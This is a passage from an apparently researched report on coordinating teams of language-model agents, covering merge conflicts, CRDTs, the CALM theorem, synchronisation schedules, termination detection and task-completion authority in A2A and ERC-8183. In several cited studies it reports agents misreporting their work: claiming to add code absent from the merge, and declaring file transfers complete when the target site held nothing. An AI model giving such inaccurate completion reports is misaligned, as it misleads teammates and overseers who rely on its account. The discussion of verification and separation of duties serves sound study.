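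The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. But agents said much less about what their code should do. In one run, they had to add two options to the same function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers. One option should have been off by default, but the second agent reported it as on. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

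Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent reported adding a check at particular lines, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner couldn't see that agent's branch and had relied on the report. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as by leaving a direct question unanswered.

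Adding more agents lowered the success rate on a subset of 46 tasks, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Results with newer models

CooperBench (2026), the project's website, reports a May 2026 repeat of the test with GPT-5.5. One agent solved 56% of the tasks, and two agents with a shared Git repository solved 51%. The gap had shrunk from about 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to five, but the shared repository may account for some of this, because the agents could now fetch each other's work. The shared repository also created a new problem, as both agents in 32% of pairs submitted identical code, which often contained only one of the two features.

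A third arrangement did better than a single agent, with a success rate of 61%. One agent acted as lead, combining both features and testing the result. The two agents shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. In a smaller test, removing the scratchpad cut successes from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46. The lead usually worked for about two minutes after its partner had finished, so the team took longer than a single agent. When the team failed, the combined code was usually too broken for any test to run.

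*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken, so the success rates above are uncertain. Its system turns repeated problems into rules that software enforces, such as a review for every change to a shared interface. On 47 pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, two ordinary agents solved 13, and two agents using Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to mean much, but two ordinary agents solved only half as many pairs as one agent.

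The gap is also large in a newer benchmark, ParallACT. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study agents that work for different developers and may not know about each other. In their *complementary* tasks, the two features must use a common interface. In their *contradictory* tasks, the two features require changes to the same code that cannot simply be merged, although a joint solution exists.

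| Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary tasks | Contradictory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory tasks on which a Git merge of the two reference solutions fails, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary merges succeed. Telling agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally discussed the right parts of the code, but they often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

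### Data types that merge automatically

Some data can merge without conflicts because its structure leaves nothing to resolve. *Conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs, let each agent change its own copy and combine copies later. In one common kind, the merge operation, written ⊔, has three properties:

- a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a, so the order of the copies doesn't matter.
- (a ⊔ b) ⊔ c = a ⊔ (b ⊔ c), so it doesn't matter which copies merge first.
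- a ⊔ a = a, so merging the same copy twice does no harm.

A set of findings that only grows has all three properties if merging keeps every finding that appears in either copy. If agent A has findings {1, 2} and agent B has {2, 3}, the merged set is {1, 2, 3}.

A shared count of completed tests needs more care, because adding two copies' totals counts some tests twice if the copies merge again. Each copy therefore keeps a separate number for every agent, and a merge takes the larger of the two values for each agent. Suppose A's copy records 3 tests by A and 1 by B, while B's copy records 2 by A and 4 by B. The merged copy records 3 by A and 4 by B, a total of 7. This works because only A can raise A's number, so the larger value is always the more recent.

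These data types guarantee that copies that have received the same updates become identical, but the contents can still be wrong. A merged set can contain two findings that contradict each other. A text CRDT would keep both agents' changes to the price service, but the service would still return the old price.

### The CALM theorem

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain when a team can do without coordination altogether. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program is *monotonic* if new facts can add to its conclusions but never withdraw one. In symbols, if F and G are sets of facts and P gives the program's conclusions, then

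F ⊆ G ⟹ P(F) ⊆ P(G).

The theorem states that a program can be consistent without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is *consistent* if its outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. *Coordination* means waiting for messages from others before continuing, apart from those that deliver the facts themselves.

In a monotonic program, an agent can announce a conclusion as soon as its facts support it, because no later fact can invalidate it. Once all the agents have all the facts, they reach the same conclusions. In any other program, some conclusion holds only if a certain fact is absent. An agent that hasn't received that fact can't tell whether it doesn't exist or hasn't arrived yet, so it must wait until the others confirm that they have nothing more to send.

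Suppose several agents look for bugs and add their findings to a log from which nobody deletes anything.

| Conclusion from the log | Could a later entry overturn it? | Needs coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has found a bug in the login page | No | No |
| The team has found at least ten bugs | No | No |
| The team has found exactly ten bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has found a bug in the login page | Yes | Yes |

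Agents can therefore add findings to the log without coordinating, but some conclusions from it require coordination. For example, agents can maintain a minimum count that rises as they add findings, but they must coordinate to establish a final total. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, lists counting among the tasks that need no coordination, which is true only of the minimum count.

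Meiklejohn applies the theorem to a study in which agents planned trips using a shared notebook that they could only add to. With the notebook and an orchestrator, the agents produced acceptable plans in 25% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. The theorem explains why the notebook needed no locks, but not why the plans were better. Even though agents can only add to the notebook, a conclusion such as "this trip stays within budget" can change when one of them adds another hotel.

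A plan that gets revised is not monotonic. If it specifies PostgreSQL and a planner later changes it to SQLite, the conclusion "we are using PostgreSQL" no longer holds. Saving each revision as a new log entry preserves the history but doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that has read version 3 can't tell from its own copy whether version 4 exists. Forbidding revisions doesn't fully solve it either, because two agents can propose different databases at the same time, and the team still has to choose between them. However, a team can limit coordination to the plan and let agents add findings freely.

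### Merging prose at Chroma

The database company Chroma ran into these problems with Foundation, a product in which many agents write and revise a shared wiki. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes an early version that used Git to resolve conflicts and "threw away more finished work than anything else we tried". Lines of code mostly correspond to separate instructions, and most edits to code are local, but agents editing prose often summarise or reorganise whole passages, so their changes overlap more.

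Escriva describes eight writes that agents abandoned. They gave up on three after repeated conflicts and on four because another agent had changed the page since they read it. In the eighth case, the agent correctly found that the page already contained the information it was going to add. Agents often decided not to update the wiki's main page. One wrote, "I'll skip the root page update since there's a concurrent write happening."

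Chroma replaced Git with locks on individual pages. An agent locks each page when first reading it, and if two agents need each other's pages, the one with the newer batch of source material gives up its locks and tries again later. Unlike the locking system in the canary test, which undoes the work of an agent that gives way, Foundation leaves the agent's finished pages in the wiki. On its next attempt, the agent reads those pages and continues from there.

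This saves expensive reasoning, but readers may see a set of changes when only some of the pages have been updated. Escriva considers that acceptable for a wiki and reports that the resulting errors appear harmless. The account is from the company that built the system and includes no controlled comparison with Git.

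## When agents should synchronise

Locks, notifications and merges all bring an agent's view of the shared state up to date, but a builder must still decide how often to use them. Agents that rarely synchronise act on old information and repeat each other's work, but synchronising constantly fills their contexts with updates and leaves them waiting for much of the job.

### Five schedules

A *barrier* is a synchronisation point that no agent may pass until all have reached it. It is the strictest of the common schedules.

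| Schedule | Who waits | What can be stale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a barrier | Everyone, for the slowest agent | Anything that changed during the round | Idle agents |
| Periodic broadcast | Nobody | Anything that changed since the last broadcast | Every agent reads every report, relevant or not |
| On an event, such as a merge or a change to something already read | Only an agent that needs the event | Anything the software doesn't treat as an event | Tracking who depends on what |
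| Only before an irreversible act | The agents that must approve the act | Everything until then | Redoing work based on old information |
| None | Nobody | Everything an agent has read | Duplicated work, and conflicts that appear at the end |

Teams often combine schedules. CoAgent, for example, notifies agents of changes as they happen and holds back irreversible actions until earlier agents have finished.

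With periodic broadcasts, the builder chooses how old the agents' information can get. Suppose a file changes at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and a broadcast describes it every four minutes. The latest description is then out of date about 18% of the time. Broadcasting every two minutes would cut this to about 9%, but every agent would have to read twice as many broadcasts.

### What a barrier costs

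Suppose four agents work in rounds with a barrier at the end of each.

| Agent | Minutes working | Minutes waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 22 |

Removing the barriers between rounds of work, where every agent waits for the slowest, helps most if a different agent is slow each time. Suppose four agents take 2, 3, 3 and 10 minutes in each round. With barriers, each round takes 10 minutes, so the team uses 40 agent-minutes per round and spends 22 of them waiting. Four rounds take 40 minutes. If each agent takes 2, 3, 3 and 10 minutes in some order over the four rounds, it has only 18 minutes of work, and without barriers the whole team could finish in that time. If the same agent is slow in every round, it needs 40 minutes either way, and the other three could save time only by taking over some of its work.

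Real differences in speed can be much larger. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for three models that answered questions in rounds and read each other's reasoning between rounds. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Dropping one slow model would not have solved the problem, because the slowest model changed between rounds. On easier maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

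The Aegean system stops waiting once enough agents agree. It cut the average time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, while accuracy stayed within 2.5% of the alternatives. However, an early majority may not last. In one example, two of three agents first answered 17, but after the agents read each other's reasoning, two gave the correct answer, 13. Aegean can therefore require agreement to persist before it accepts an answer. Its guarantee that later answers are never worse assumes that agents can recognise the best reasoning they see. This is optimistic, since the small Qwen agents in the earlier MedQA experiment abandoned more than half of their right answers after reading a wrong agent's full reasoning.

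Letting agents choose their own tasks also reduces waiting, because fast agents can take over work from slow ones. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds when agents chose their tasks and 2.64 seconds when the researchers assigned them. But the teams with assigned tasks finished faster overall, with a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent, compared with 0.88 times for teams that chose their own. Agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started work before its prerequisites existed. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 when tasks were assigned.

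Some waiting comes from the task itself. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, *Amdahl's law* limits the speed of s agents to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times that of one agent. When half the work must happen in sequence, five agents can be at most 1.67 times as fast as one, whatever their schedule.

### Waiting only for what an agent needs

*SyncPlan* (2026), a system for agents in a game, puts explicit wait steps into each agent's plan, such as waiting for a teammate to arrive. A wait step blocks only the agent whose plan contains it. The software detects deadlocks by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for and searching for cycles.

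*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its system, DeLM, replaces the lead agent with a shared log and a task queue. Agents publish a finding as soon as it could help someone else. They read the log when they start, before each new subproblem or hypothesis, before combining the final work, and before submitting it. If an agent needs something that isn't ready, it does other work first. It waits only when it has nothing else to do, until another agent publishes something or stops, or a time limit expires.

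On one task, building a games console in software, four DeLM agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 spent 2% of their time waiting. Agents in Claude Code's usual arrangement, where a main agent delegates to helpers, spent 44%, and DeLM finished 5.5 times faster. Mao and colleagues removed parts of DeLM to find out which ones made it faster. The table shows the speed of two agents on ten long command-line tasks, relative to one agent working alone.

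| Arrangement | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents publish only after finishing a subtask | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents cannot see what the others are doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Agents send direct messages instead of using a log | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Removing any one part eliminated most or all of the gain. DeLM was also more accurate than a single agent, by 13.3 percentage points with GPT-6 Astra and 11.7 with Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence for this is weaker, since there were only ten tasks with three runs each, and the GPT-6 Astra scores varied widely between runs. Four agents were faster than two but 3 to 4 points less accurate, because each agent assembled more of its solution from pieces that others had built.

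Agents can also lose finished work during a long wait. On ten software engineering tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 50.0% when it was told to use helpers. Most of the failed runs ended with an empty submission or a timeout, often because the main agent held back its final commit while it waited for helpers. By default, Claude Code waits up to 600 seconds for helpers, then stops them and exits. An agent should therefore save a usable version before it starts to wait.

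*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents generally succeeded less often when they worked asynchronously than when they worked synchronously. The paper attributes this to model calls that took about 20 seconds, a long delay for tasks that depend on timing.

### Silo-Bench: data split among many agents

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can solve a problem when each holds only part of the data. They used 30 tasks, teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, three models and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts or shared files), for a total of 1,620 runs. All agents acted in parallel in each round, and messages sent in one round arrived at the start of the next. An agent could submit an answer at any time, but then took no further part.

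The table gives the average share of agents that submitted the right answer.

| Kind of task | Example | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one result from each agent | Find the largest number | 62.0% | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| Exchange data with neighbours | Compute running totals | 35.1% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Exchange data with everyone | Sort a list | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
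| All tasks | | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek's score fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. Part of this fall came from the total amount of data, which grew with the team. A single agent that had all the data also did worse as the amount increased. The paper uses these single-agent scores to estimate how much the need to coordinate lowers scores. The estimate is uncertain because the paper reports two different scores for pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents, an average of about 62% in this comparison and 34% in its overall results.

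Liu and colleagues then classified the failures in about 300 runs, half of which had succeeded. A run could have more than one kind of failure.

| Failure | Definition | Share of analysed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | An agent submits before hearing from enough others to work out the answer | 37.2% | An agent contacted 28 of 100 agents and submitted 208 instead of 114 |
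| Consensus failure | The agents submit more than one answer | 29.9% | 100 agents submitted 12 different answers |
| Computation error | An agent has all the data but gets the answer wrong | 28.6% | An agent submitted 619 instead of 620 |

Premature submission and consensus failure occurred together in 67 runs. An agent that submits early can't correct its answer or help the others agree. The barriers between rounds didn't prevent early submission, because each agent still decided for itself when to submit. A barrier before submission would have kept every agent available until the team had exchanged enough data.

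Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for exact answers. That gap is weak evidence, because partial correctness on these tasks includes answers close to the right one, which an agent could reach without hearing from every other agent. The computation errors are better evidence, because the agents that made them had received all the data, according to the logs. But premature submission was more common than computation errors, so many agents also had trouble gathering the data.

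Choosing a leader didn't solve the problem on tasks that required everyone to exchange data. On these tasks, no run succeeded when one agent began to receive far more messages than the others, while a third of runs without such a leader did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the volume of data overwhelmed the leader.

These were open-weight models from 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents running on newer models still submit early. The strong DeLM results don't show whether newer models can combine divided data, because every DeLM agent could see the whole task.

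### A broadcast every four minutes

Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents, usually four, build ten web applications from written requirements. Their software, LegoGent, synchronises the team in three ways:

- About every four minutes, it broadcasts a report with four fields for each agent: completed work, test evidence, blockers and next steps.
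- Between broadcasts, agents can send each other direct messages. In one run they opened 52 such conversations.
- A gate ends the round only when all agents are idle and the required artefacts, such as a working part of the application, exist.

After each of up to three rounds, an automated grader tested the application and sent the agents a list of faults to repair. The researchers compared ten ways of organising a team, seven of which appear below. Scores are out of 100 and come from the best round. Both columns of figures are averages across three models (DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2) and all ten projects.

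| Mode | How the agents work | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | One agent writes acceptance tests before the others write code | 83.3 | 142 |
| Rotation | Agents swap roles each round and leave notes for their successors | 83.3 | 145 |
| Feature squad | Each agent builds one feature from database to screen | 82.5 | 131 |
| Pipeline | Architect, backend, frontend and testing agents work almost one at a time | 81.9 | 145 |
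| Manager oversight | A manager plans and reviews, but writes no code | 81.6 | 148 |
| Swarming | Agents take tasks from a shared list | 79.3 | 137 |
| Open-source review | Changes need a reviewer's approval | 73.5 | 138 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because most combinations ran only once. Some individual results differed far more. On the instant-messaging project, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 90 with the pipeline and 43 with open-source review.

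On these averages, the pipeline mode was neither the quickest nor the best, although Ren and colleagues conclude that structured pipelines converge fastest and give the highest quality. More surprisingly, the pipeline mode took only about 10% longer than feature squads, even though its agents worked almost one at a time and the squads' agents all worked in parallel. Parallel teams often lost time repairing overlapping changes, particularly in swarming and open-source review.

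Every mode used the same four-minute broadcast interval, so the study doesn't show whether four minutes is a good choice. An interval that suits agents building a web application could be far too long for agents repairing a live cluster.

### Agreeing before an action, and common staleness

*CoAct*, a design presented at ICML 2026, lets agents search or calculate without asking each other, but requires them to decide jointly on any *stateful* action, meaning one that changes a shared or external environment. This is stricter than synchronising only before irreversible acts, because it also covers changes that someone could undo. Agents also write short messages about useful discoveries to a shared memory.

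CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents that talked without a fixed structure. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis, and tasks involving simulated or real users' accounts and services. CoAct also used tokens more efficiently than unstructured discussion did. But adding agents beyond a small team didn't always help, and neither did using a more capable model.

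A joint decision can be wrong if all the agents rely on the same outdated information. Suppose four agents receive a broadcast at noon that a disk has plenty of free space. Another program then fills the disk, and at 12:03 the agents vote unanimously to start a large data import. Their agreement adds no evidence about the disk, because all four votes are based on the noon broadcast.

Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, call low disagreement despite high uncertainty *stale consensus*. They show that it can arise even when agents read the state at different times, if the state tends to return to an average. Suppose the load on a server keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from the average each minute, plus random changes. One agent read the load a minutes ago and another read it g minutes earlier still. Measured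 as shares of the load's long-run variance, the uncertainty of the agent with the newer reading and the expected squared difference between the two agents' best forecasts are

uncertainty = 1 − ρ²ᵃ, disagreement = ρ²ᵃ(1 − ρ²ᵍ).

With ρ = 0.9 and readings one minute apart, the values are:

| Age of the newer reading | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 19% |
| 5 minutes | 65% | 7% |
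| 10 minutes | 88% | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 99% | 0.3% |

As their readings age, both agents rely more on the long-run average, so their forecasts converge even though they have less information about the current load. This doesn't happen if the state doesn't tend to return to an average, and language models may repeat an old reading instead of adjusting it. In agent teams, a shared broadcast is probably the more common cause of stale consensus. Recording the time of each reading would expose the problem, and rereading the disk's free space just before the import would prevent the error.

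### Detecting that all work has stopped

A team also needs to know when nobody has anything left to do. Asking each agent in turn whether it is idle isn't enough, because an agent that has already answered may receive a message and start working again. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) gives the standard definition for programs that communicate by messages: work has stopped when every program is idle and no messages are in transit. An idle program can resume work only if a message arrives.

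Safra's algorithm checks both conditions by passing a token around a ring. This token is a small control message, unrelated to the tokens of text that models read. In its basic form, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Each agent counts the messages it has sent minus those it has received since it last passed on the token.
2. When the lead is idle, it sends out a white token with a total of zero.
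3. Each agent keeps the token until it is idle, then adds its count to the total, resets the count and passes the token on.
4. An agent that has received a message since its last turn is black. It turns the token black and becomes white again.
5. When the token returns and the lead is idle, the lead adds its own count and applies the same colour rule. If the total is zero and the token is white, all work has stopped. Otherwise, the lead sends out a new white token.

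The colour is necessary because the total can be zero while an agent is still working, as in this example with a lead, a developer and a tester.

| Event | Developer's count | Tester's count | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idle developer passes on the token | 0 | 0 | 0, white |
| The tester sends the developer a bug report, and the developer starts work | −1 | +1 | 0, white |
| The developer replies that it will fix the bug | 0 | 0 | 0, white |
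| The tester finishes and passes on the token | 0 | 0 | 0, black |

The lead receives a total of zero while the developer is still fixing the bug. But the tester turned the token black because it had received the developer's reply, so the lead must check again. On the next circuit, the developer keeps the token until it has fixed the bug.

If an agent crashes while holding the token, the basic algorithm never finishes. Fokkink and colleagues' version repairs the ring and sends a replacement token, but it needs a reliable way to detect crashes. This is difficult with language models, because an agent that is thinking for a long time can look like one that has crashed. When a single harness runs all the agents, it can check their states and mailboxes together, as long as it also checks for background commands and timers that could wake an agent.

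Detecting that work has stopped doesn't show that it succeeded. An agent usually becomes idle because its model's output ended its loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that in OpenAI's and Anthropic's development kits, for example, the loop normally ends when the model produces output without a tool call. Two agents waiting for each other's replies also meet the definition of stopped work, since both are idle and no message is in transit. SyncPlan's search for cycles would identify this as a deadlock.

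One LegoGent broadcast lists all four agents as idle for about four minutes. One of them reported that errors at the model's provider had crashed the other three, and its next steps still included repairing the group chat, rerunning tests and writing documents. LegoGent labels these broadcasts as progress reports rather than signals of completion, and its gate also requires the artefacts to exist. But those artefacts can still be faulty. The application from the first round of that run scored 79 out of 100, and users could not cancel their accounts.

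## Who has the authority to say a task has succeeded

An agent that reports a task as done may mean that it has stopped, that it has carried out the steps, that the result is correct, or that someone has accepted it. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, studied a task in which these differences matter. An agent had to copy a file to a second storage site within 30 seconds and confirm that the file had arrived.

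| Meaning of "done" | In the file task | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped | The model's output contains no further tool call | The harness |
| The agent has carried out the steps | The agent requested the transfer and the service accepted the request | The harness, from its log of tool calls |
| The result is correct | The second site holds the whole file before the deadline | Anyone who can read the second site and knows what the user wanted |
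| Someone has accepted the result | The user treats the task as finished | Whoever has the authority to accept it |

In the tests without artificial faults, agents reported 21 transfers as complete that had not met the requirement. In five of these, the agent treated the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the data had arrived, although the second site still held zero bytes. Nine other transfers met the requirement, but the agent never reported them complete.

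Some systems distinguish in software between an agent stopping and its task succeeding. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes computer-checked proofs. When its model stops calling tools, the harness compiles the proof and checks that it covers the requested theorems. If the check fails, the agent gets feedback and continues. Different parts of a system can also report different statuses for the same task. In *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), the software that runs the agent may report a task as completed while the user still sees it as running because the result file hasn't arrived. The evaluation therefore records which component each status came from.

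### Joint commitment and mutual belief

Even an agent that is right about having finished must tell the others. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with two drivers. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver merely intends to do this as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

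Their remedy is *joint commitment*. When two members are jointly committed to a goal, each must be in one of three states:

- The member doesn't believe the goal is achieved and still wants to achieve it.
- The member believes the goal is achieved and wants both members to believe this mutually.
- The member believes the goal is impossible and wants both members to believe this mutually.

These duties last until the members mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) say the duty to inform also applies to a member who privately concludes that the goal has become irrelevant.

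Two people hold a *mutual belief* when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. A member's private belief isn't enough because the others can't act on it. If a coding agent fixes a bug and goes idle without telling its teammates, one of them may keep working on the same bug or think that the agent has crashed. Joint commitment also lets members keep working when a teammate goes quiet, because they can rely on being told if their work has become pointless.

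Agents cannot establish such an endless series of beliefs with messages that may get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove this for *common knowledge*, a stricter condition because only true things can be known. If Eφ means that everyone in a group knows φ, and E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then common knowledge is

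Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

In one illustration of the problem, two generals will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. Even if the message arrives, A doesn't know that it did, so B sends a confirmation. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

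The proof is by induction. If no messages are delivered, B doesn't know about the attack, so the generals cannot coordinate it. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message gets lost. So k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

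Many agent tasks don't need common knowledge, because the agents don't have to stop at the same moment. If a lead agent records in a shared task list that a job is finished, a teammate that reads the list late only wastes some work. Halpern and Moses note that the levels of knowledge coincide when processors share a memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents. Language-model agents don't fully meet this condition, because each agent's context may hold an old copy of the list.

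Under the theory of joint commitment, a member who believes that the goal is achieved must inform the other, and the commitment ends when both believe it, even if they are wrong. The theory does not settle whether the first member to believe it is right. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the team can always reach the correct mutual belief, but they observe that a party to a contract must be prepared to show the other that it has met the goal, which is why contracts usually specify concrete deliverables.

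Philosophers disagree about who may end a joint activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Gilbert holds that everyone must agree. Roth suggests that one member may end it alone if circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think that member has made a mistake. In an agent team, Roth's rule would let any agent announce success as long as the others could object. An objection would help only if someone had checked the work.

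### Six ways to assign the authority

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) compares who checks the work in several systems. In CAMEL, an early system of two conversing agents, the work passes if the partner agrees. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator checks it. When Cursor's coding agent changes a user interface, it takes a screenshot of the result and decides for itself whether to continue. The table lists three other arrangements.

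| Who decides | Typical error | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | Treats completed steps as a correct result | Little beyond the work itself | Cursor's agent with screenshots |
| The orchestrator | Ends the task while others are still working | One agent must follow everyone's progress | Magentic-One |
| Peers, by agreement or vote | Agree on a shared mistake | Several extra model calls | CAMEL |
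| A separate judge | Relies on the worker's account | An extra model call per decision | The judge in Cursor's large coding teams |
| A test or environment check | Misses faults that the test doesn't cover | Someone must write the test and give it access | The storage check by Orzechowski and colleagues |
| A person | Approves work without examining all of it | Delay and hours of attention | Code review at Cursor |

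Orzechowski and colleagues compared some of these arrangements on the same 56 transfers, 23 of which had missed the requirement. Relying on the agents' reports would have meant accepting 21 of the 23. A language model that judged the agent's transcript, but couldn't see the storage, accepted none of the 23 but also failed to approve 20 of the 33 successful transfers. Reading the second site once, when the agent reported, gave one wrong result.

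The more work agents produce, the more effort it takes a person to review and accept it. Lin describes agents that spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new version passed automated checks but still needed careful human review. A reviewer who cannot read that much code has to rely partly on the tests, so in practice authority is shared between the reviewer and the tests.

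Authority can also pass through several levels. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes B responsible for verifying C's part. A then has to verify what B delivers.

### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties*, the rule that nobody should both carry out a sensitive task and approve it, is much older than AI. In accounting, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice should not also authorise its payment. A false invoice then gets through only if a second person makes a mistake or joins the fraud. The rule also helps catch honest errors, because the second person may not share the first one's assumptions.

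Software teams apply a similar rule when they require a change to pass acceptance tests before release. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) bases its design on this practice. A worker may claim that a task is complete but cannot approve the claim. The verifier can block the claim but cannot change the work, because it would then be approving its own changes.

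Orzechowski and colleagues draw on service-level agreements, contracts that specify how well a service must perform. These agreements separate the promise from the measurement of whether it was kept. WS-Agreement, a standard from 2007, also allows terms that bind the customer. In the file task, the agent is the storage service's customer and must get the file to the second site in time.

A second agent that reads only the worker's report provides little independent checking. In the storage system, an operator therefore sets the requirement before the agent starts, and an ordinary program then checks it by reading the storage directly. Neither the agent's report nor its interpretation counts as evidence.

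Telling the worker exactly what the check requires can improve its work, but it doesn't make its claims reliable. When agents received the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking, failed transfers fell from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common standard that lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and its developers finalised version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol.

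A task in A2A has one of nine states. It can be submitted, working, waiting for input or waiting for authentication. Four states are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. "Rejected" means the agent declined the task, not that the client refused the result. The ninth state, unspecified, means the state is unknown.

The agent doing the work sets the task's state to "completed". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol, defines this state to mean that the task "has finished successfully" and describes status updates as events that the agent sends. In Ghumare's sample server, the agent's code sends its result and then sends "completed" with the text "Done!", without checking anything.

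A2A has no task state that separates a claimed result from a verified one, and none of the 11 operations in its reference lets a client accept or refuse a finished result. The completed state is also final. In an example from the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then wants the boat in red. The agent has to open a new task for the change. The first task stays completed, and it would do so even if the picture had not shown a sailboat.

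This is partly deliberate, because A2A doesn't give the client access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The A2A Project describes the client as "the real judge" of whether a result is acceptable, but leaves it to the client to record which version it accepts. An orchestrator can therefore keep its own list of accepted tasks, and it would be a mistake to count a task as accepted just because the agent marked it "completed".

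*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) adds five states to A2A's, including one for tasks waiting for human approval. But it keeps "completed" unchanged and has no state for a verified result.

### A life cycle that separates claims from acceptance

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying agents through the Ethereum blockchain, separates submitting work from declaring it complete. The client first locks up the payment. The worker can mark the job as submitted, but only a named evaluator can then mark it as completed, which releases the payment, or as rejected, which refunds the client. If the evaluator hasn't decided by a set date, anyone can trigger the refund.

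The evaluator can be a program. In the *ERC-8183* discussion forum, one developer described a program that asked three language models to check a job. Two approved it and the third found the evidence insufficient. The program rejected the job because it required more than two-thirds agreement. The client can also be the evaluator. This weakens the separation between the two roles, because the client could then reject good work and recover its money.

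Nguyen and Tran's life cycle has more states, including one for failed claims that the team can still repair. The following table applies it to a fault in the file task, where some agents gave a site's display name instead of the internal identifier the service needed.

| Step | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator sets the requirement and the agent starts | In progress |
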